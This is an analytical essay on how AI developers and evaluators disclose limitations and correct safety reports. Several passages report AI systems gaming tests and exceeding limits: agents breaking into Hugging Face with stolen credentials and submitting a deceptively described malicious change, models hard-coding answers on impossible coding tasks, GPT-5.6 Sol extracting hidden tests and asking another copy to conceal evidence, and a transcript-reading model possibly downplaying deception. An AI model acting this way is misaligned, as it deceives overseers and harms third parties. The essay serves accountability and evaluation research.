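Anthropic has a good defence, because it voluntarily disclosed the policy on the day of release, in plain words and with an estimate of how many requests it would affect. A reader quoted the passage on Hacker News 52 minutes after someone linked to the card there, and the policy was gone by the end of the next day. If Anthropic had said nothing, users might never have found out, because a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary bad one. Harsh criticism may also discourage other companies from disclosing similar policies.

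This defence works for accountability, which needs only one reader to notice the passage. If 1,000 people open a card and each has a 1% chance of noticing it, somebody almost certainly will. For a less famous model whose card attracts 50 such readers, the chance that anyone notices falls to about 40%. In both cases, 99% of readers miss the passage, which matters if they need the information to decide whether to use the model. Although Anthropic's passage gave adequate notice to the public watchdogs who read system cards, it was a poor way to inform the customers it affected.

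Relying on others to pass on the information also introduces errors. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable would originally have defaulted to a less capable model for these requests, although Anthropic had expressly said that Fable would not do this.

### METR's note at the top of the gpt-oss review

METR opened its October 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments with a "note on independence", disclosing that a nondisclosure agreement required it to share the post with OpenAI "for review and approval". Readers therefore knew, before they saw any findings, that OpenAI could have blocked them. METR did not think Anthropic had the same power over its review of the sabotage report.

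Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and train it further, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Its researchers trained the model to be better at harmful biology and hacking tasks, a method called malicious fine-tuning. METR reviewed that method but not the decision to release the model. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned the elicitation of dangerous capabilities or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR made 17:

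| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | High-urgency ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI said it had adopted nine recommendations. The difference may come from the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR classed as partly addressed. OpenAI implemented only three of the 11 less urgent ones.

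Some of the changes were substantial. An early version of ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected version. It also added protocols with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data to make the training more like the test. METR had asked for plots showing how the biology and hacking results improved as the model used more computing power to answer, and OpenAI made a narrower change by supplying them for one test.

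OpenAI partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers it dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI answered that it judges this holistically. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

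METR's discussion of this recommendation originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats drafts as confidential. METR removed it, disclosed the removal in a footnote to the opening note, and said that its conclusions had not changed. It makes sense to disclose OpenAI's power of approval in the note itself and the edit in a footnote, because the power of approval affects how far a reader can trust the whole review, while the edit affects one passage. The footnote still matters because the edit concerned the only urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met, and readers can't tell what the comparison would have shown.

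### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In August, METR published a report on the agents with a title beginning *Brief independent investigation*, and critics soon disputed the word "independent".

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to what happened from July 7 to July 13 and to a list of seven questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, although OpenAI invited the investigators back twice for more data and experiments. They could not query the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They had little time to read a huge number of transcripts, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's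 GPT-5.6 models to do it. OpenAI paid for this work, which would have cost about $400,000 at its public prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had played a minor part in the incident.

METR disclosed these conditions in scattered places. It gave the cost in the "Setup and timeline" section and in footnote 3. It said in the text that it couldn't query the main model, and gave OpenAI's explanation in footnote 47.

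Footnote 58 describes a more serious problem. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with an innocent-looking description, to a private Hugging Face project. The GPT-5.6 model that read the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR called its analysis substantially misleading. A second model that METR used to check the episode suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found no specific evidence that either model had intentionally played down the deception.

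That footnote is directly relevant to a section of the report headed "Agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans". If the models reading the transcripts tended to excuse deception, they would have reported too few cases of it. METR may have checked enough transcripts by hand to be confident in the finding anyway, but the warning still belongs next to the heading, because a reader who misses it will trust the word "rarely" too much.

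Critics also objected that OpenAI could redact the report, or refuse future access if it disliked the result. One argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. The same critic praised the investigators' work, said they had acknowledged the conditions, and blamed OpenAI for imposing them. Others pointed to the two return visits and thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

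METR seems to have reached its own conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, which determined what METR could draw conclusions about. "Independent" therefore describes the analysis better than it describes the investigation as a whole. A report that uses the word in its title should state the scope immediately below the title.

### Does emphasis change what readers believe?

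Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which readers of AI safety reports see the same caveat in different places. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers call writing "spin" if it makes a treatment look better than the results justify. A typical example is describing a statistically nonsignificant result as "encouraging". *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials, most often as optimistic wording. According to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, clinicians and policymakers often rely on abstracts and conclusions because full papers take time to read and aren't always accessible.

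Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested the effect of spin in the SPIIN trial, published in 2014. They collected abstracts of cancer trials in which the main result was not statistically significant but the conclusion contained spin, and wrote a second version of each without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without, and asked them to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

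*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians who read abstracts with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points lower for rigour and were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article.

The effect is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation judging from the width of the interval, which extends almost to zero. If you picked one clinician at random from each group, the one who had read the spin would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin made no difference. Still, spin affected the judgment of specialists reading about their own field. Their lower marks for rigour suggest that some of them suspected a problem, but as a group they still thought better of the treatment.

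SPIIN supports only part of the argument about placement, because Boutron and colleagues varied the wording of an abstract rather than the distance between a claim and its caveat. They also measured clinicians' opinions, not their treatment decisions. A developer could even cite the clinicians' greater interest in the full article to argue that a bold summary leads people to the details. Only one other report among the 35 in the systematic review had examined how spin affects readers' interpretation. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) later studied patients and caregivers reading news stories, and again found that spin made treatments seem more beneficial. Those readers are more like the people who learn about a new AI model from the press than clinicians are.

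Readers who go on to the full text may not get a more balanced account. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of trials with nonsignificant main results and found spin in 48% of the conclusions in abstracts and 54% of those in the main text.

### Which limitations belong beside the claim

Putting every caveat first would make reports worse. The executive summary of the Fable card covers seven subjects in about two pages, and the tests behind it all have limitations. Readers who had to get through dozens of warnings before the first result would probably skip them. Developers might also fall back on general warnings, such as "test results may not reflect real use", which are true of nearly every test and so don't help the reader judge a particular one. Readers would also take a caveat's prominence as a sign of its importance.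 Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks in one programming test because the reference programs did badly on them. Someone comparing scores on that test needs to know this, but it would be a distraction at the top of the card.

A more workable rule is that a limitation belongs beside the headline claim if it could change that claim, and can otherwise stay with the test it concerns. A writer can check by adding the limitation to the claim and asking whether the original claim is still true and still means the same to the people who will rely on it. Anthropic's promise to discuss each new safeguard was untrue once there was a fourth, and its statement that Fable performed like Mythos whenever it didn't switch to Opus needed an exception. That exception belonged beside the claim even though it covered only 0.03% of traffic, because the announcement misdescribed the product to the users affected.

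Anthropic could have included this limitation in one sentence, perhaps "For some requests about building frontier AI models, Fable 5 will give weaker answers without telling the user." It did this well elsewhere in the card. In the executive summary, it says the model doesn't cross the threshold for help with novel biological weapons, then immediately calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

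By the same rule, METR was right to begin its gpt-oss review by disclosing OpenAI's power of approval. The Hugging Face report should state its dates and mention the missing model beside its main findings. The $400,000 figure can stay in a footnote, but the fact that OpenAI paid should appear near the word "independent" because it affects how readers understand that word.

The rule has to apply to every document that repeats the claim. OpenAI followed it in its report on accidentally graded reasoning, which opened with the main limitation. It did not follow it in its launch announcement for Astra, which gave a 0% rate without a caveat like the one in the system card.

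The main weakness is that the developer decides which limitations could change the claim and has a reason to decide that few could. An outside reviewer could help by naming the limitation that would most alter the summary and checking whether the summary includes it. Reviewers might disagree about which limitation to name, but once they have chosen one, anyone can check where the report states it, even without access to the model or its training data. A standard such as STREAM could score the limitation's placement as easily as it scores a missing sample size.

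## Corrections and withdrawals after publication

Even a report that states its limitations in the right place can contain a wrong figure. Developers and evaluators find errors after publication, and how they correct these errors determines whether people who relied on the first version learn of the change.

### Four ways to change a claim

Suppose again that the monitor crashed on 80 of the 200 invented tests for deception. The developer could correct the number and report no deception in 120 tests, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1.5% to 2.5%. If it learns instead that all the tasks were in English, it could keep the number and narrow the claim to office work in English. If the monitor could not recognise deception at all, the developer should withdraw the claim. The developer could instead replace the old file without telling anyone. This can hide a correction,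 a narrowing or a withdrawal, so people who read the old version may go on repeating the mistake.

Readers need five things from a correction: the date, the old text, the new text, the reason and the effect on the conclusion. The date tells them whether they relied on the faulty version. With both texts, they can find and fix anything they copied. The reason helps them judge whether other results have the same fault, since a monitor that crashed in one test may have crashed in others. The effect is the hardest for an outsider to work out. Correcting the number of tests from 200 to 120 might not affect the conclusion, but it would matter a great deal if the developer had decided to release the model only with an upper bound on the failure rate below 2%.

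### A new figure above an old conclusion

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported how often its models cheated on coding tasks that it had secretly made impossible, for example by putting a bug in one of the tests the code had to pass. An honest model would report the problem. A cheating one might write code that returned the expected answer for that test alone. Anthropic ran the tasks once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt telling the model to write a general solution and report any faulty tests. In September, Anthropic corrected the cheating rates:

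| Model | Minimal instructions, May | Anti-cheating prompt, May | Minimal instructions, September | Anti-cheating prompt, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 10% | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% | 78% | 80% |

Anthropic's footnote gives the old and new figures for the anti-cheating prompt but explains the change only as "an error in the original number". It attributes the smaller changes under minimal instructions to a larger sample.

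The correction reverses a comparison between the two newer models. In the May figures, the prompt reduced Opus 4's cheating by a factor of more than 9 and Sonnet 4's by a factor of 4.5, and Anthropic inferred that Opus 4 might be easier to steer. In the corrected figures, the factors are about 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not update the table's caption in the September edition, so the caption still lists Opus 4 as having the best result and a reduction of "over 9×", both of which the figures above it contradict. Anthropic's broader finding still holds, because both newer models cheated far less than Sonnet 3.7.

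Anthropic first published the correct figures on August 5, in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1. It corrected the original card four weeks later and acknowledged the earlier publication in the card's changelog. Until then, Opus 4 customers had little reason to look for the corrected score in a document about another model. The May edition remained on Anthropic's file server, with the old figures and no warning beside them. Readers can therefore compare the editions, but anyone who follows an old link will still see 5%.

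The addendum's second correction concerns a test of whether a model can get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Anthropic had shown incorrect scores on two of the test's five criteria. It published a corrected chart for all the models but didn't list the old scores. The changelog in the September edition of the Claude 4 card doesn't mention this error, although it bears on biological weapons and the first error concerns cheating at code. Anthropic says Opus 4.1 is far from reliably meeting these two criteria, so the error affected the reassuring part of the result.

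Corrections can introduce new mistakes. In the addendum, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 had the lowest cheating rate "across all categories", but the table lists 13% for Sonnet 4 and 10% for Opus 4.1 in one of the training environments.

### What changelogs leave out

Changelog entries vary in how much they explain. In the changelog for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) said it had changed the reported effort setting for the model's best result on one test from "max effort" to "high effort", so readers know exactly what to fix. For another result, it said only that it had corrected a minor error in the description. The same list covers American spelling and the rewritten account of Fable's hidden safeguard, which was by far the most important change.

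The June 30, 2026 edition of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 card had no changelog. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, captured a later edition on July 14, whose changelog recorded a July 10 update. ConductAtlas counted 251 sentence-level changes, many of them to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and saw no apparent change to the safety findings. But it said it couldn't compare the text of the two PDFs, so its summary is weak evidence about what changed. It also published a digital fingerprint of each file, which can show that the files differ but not how.

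A full notice of a change can be simple. When Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent, it said so in a dated edit to *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and gave the higher price it had planned to charge. A change to a risk figure deserves at least as full a notice. Google DeepMind's update note for its rescored Gemini result omitted the old score, so readers could not tell from the note how much the score had changed.

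Silent replacement is harder to document, because proving it requires a copy of the earlier file. Developers could make changes easier to trace by giving every edition its own permanent address and linking each old edition to the latest one.

### METR's regularization mistake

METR measures models partly by their 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has an even chance of success according to METR's fitted curve. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

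METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software. It estimates the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

Until March 3, 2026, the calculation also included a regularization penalty, which grew with the square of β and was meant to discourage extreme fits. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions that the penalty made every curve slightly too flat.

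A flatter curve exaggerates the horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve falls to 50% at eight hours if the slope, β, is 1, but at about 9.3 hours if β is 0.9. METR has few very long tasks, so its estimates for the strongest models are especially sensitive to the slope. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the horizon instead.

Removing the penalty's effect reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine had reported METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from six to nearly 98 hours. METR's corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, roughly 17% lower. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), whose author works at METR, gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

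METR disclosed the correction in stages. The update log for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a one-line entry for March 3 that identifies the mistake but gives no old or new values. On March 20, METR published a note with the equations, a comparison for every model and a discussion of other possible problems. The note contains nearly everything a reader needs, but someone who checked only the log would learn that the measurements had changed, but not by how much.

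The corrected estimate lies well inside the original interval, so the mistake mattered less than the uncertainty METR had already reported. METR also tried defensible alternatives to its method. Using other curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. METR's rough adjustment for errors in the task lengths suggested a reduction of 25–40%.

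As a check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had really failed a few. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though its results had improved, because the curve no longer had to stay flat to accommodate failures on easy tasks. A reader who took "14.5 hours" as a precise measurement would therefore have been misled even without METR's mistake.

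### When the test changes

A revised figure can reflect a change in the test rather than an error in the old figure. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Both changes were much larger than the one from the regularization fix. METR kept the old and new series available under separate version numbers, so readers can tell which one a figure belongs to.

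Anthropic's documents contain a similar change. In the original card, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of harmful requests, but in the addendum the figure for the same model is 97.27%. Anthropic explained that it had updated the prompts and run the later test only in English. Without that explanation, a reader might think that Anthropic had corrected an error or that the model had become less safe.

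METR has also narrowed a claim without changing any numbers. On May 8, 2026, it added a notice to its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The dated notice appears beside the results and applies to both old and new estimates. It also affects how much weight the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval deserves, since that is far above 16 hours.

### Three estimates and no headline

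In June 2026, METR had to decide what to publish about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, Sol planted code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
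|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting Sol's cheating attempts as failures understates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

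METR wrote that it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It could have published only the 11.3-hour figure, which came from its standard method, but readers would then have concluded that Sol was about as capable as Opus 4.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread between the figures to a scale that reads 130 pounds for a person in bare feet and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots.

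By publishing all three, METR avoided a headline it might have had to withdraw and gave readers more information than if it had published nothing. Its policy is to publish a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it can stand behind. Read strictly, that policy would have left Sol out of the results, and outsiders wouldn't have known that cheating was the reason.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is weaker support than a good measurement would have been, because the scores came from the developer and a trend can't show whether a particular model has jumped ahead of it. But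 METR disclosed this basis, so readers can discount the judgment accordingly.

### Withdrawing a test

Withdrawing a claim about a test that several developers use can affect many reports. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for AI models, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

The effect on earlier scores depends on how the tasks were broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score only 70%. A model that scored 63% would then have solved 90% of the working tasks, so the published figure would badly understate its ability. If the broken tasks accepted wrong solutions, the same 63% could include up to 30 points from wrong solutions, and the model's score on the working tasks could be as low as 47%. The first case is more worrying for safety assessment, because a developer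 might think a model was well below a danger threshold when it wasn't.

Readers can't correct the scores in an older system card using only the 30% estimate. They need a list of the faulty tasks and the model's result on each one, which usually only the developer has. Ideally, every developer that relied on the test would recalculate its score or mark it as unreliable, but withdrawing a recommendation doesn't oblige anyone else to do so.

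Developers sometimes withdraw a single piece of evidence. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a quotation attributed to Claude from the card a day after publication and listed the removal in the changelog. Readers need to know what the quotation had supported to judge whether its removal matters.

### Who can require a correction

Scientific journal editors can act when authors won't. Under guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which many journals follow, editors should consider retracting a paper if there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable. They should correct it if the error is limited and the main findings still hold. Editors should state in a retraction notice who is retracting the paper and why. The paper normally stays available with a clear label, so that people who cited it can find out what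 happened.

By these rules, the coding figures in the Claude 4 card would need a correction, since the decision to release the models didn't depend on them. An editor would presumably also have asked Anthropic to withdraw the statement that Opus 4 might be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. System cards have no outside editor, however. The company writes and hosts the card, decides whether an error is serious, and writes any correction notice.

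Outside evaluators have influence but little formal power. METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its sabotage report before publication, but only because Anthropic chose to investigate them. When METR evaluated Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and METR disclosed that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood that the review was only for confidentiality and said that its conclusions and tone had not changed as a result. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

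A government could compel a correction in some cases. California's SB 53 applies only to statements about catastrophic risk, and an error like the one in the DNA-screening scores would be much closer to that subject than an error about coding. The statute's good-faith exemption would probably protect the original mistake, but it would be harder to claim for a developer that learned of the error and then repeated the figure in a later report.

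This does not cover honest errors that are important to users but unrelated to catastrophe. A contract between a developer and an evaluator could cover some of these by giving the evaluator the right to attach a dated note to any claim about the evaluator's work. The developer would keep control of its conclusions but could no longer leave a known misstatement of the evaluator's results unmarked.

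### Whether visible corrections punish candour

Developers may fear that a changelog full of corrections will make them look less careful than a rival with an empty one. This fear has some basis. METR acknowledged in its March note that finding one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns" about others, and those concerns are reasonable.

The number of corrections a developer publishes is a poor guide to how many errors remain in its reports. Suppose one developer makes ten errors and finds and corrects eight, while another makes 20 and corrects two. The first has four times as many entries in its changelog but only two uncorrected errors, compared with 18 for the second. Readers who count each correction against a developer would therefore favour the one that checks less.

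The documented cases give limited evidence about how large the penalty for publishing a correction is. Anthropic published a correction that almost quadrupled one of the cheating rates it had reported for Opus 4. METR reduced a record estimate and then listed the correction in its *Progress Report* (2026) as part of its work for the period. Neither organisation seems to have expected the damage to outweigh the benefit. However, this evidence includes only organisations that decided to publish a correction, so it can't show how often fear of criticism leads a developer to keep quiet about an error.

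Evaluators can reduce the penalty for disclosure by giving developers credit for it. In its evaluation of Sol, METR noted that OpenAI had shared internal incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI could catch worse problems. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Likewise, an empty changelog could mean that a report has no errors or that nobody has looked for them. To tell which, readers would need to know how the developer checks its reports.
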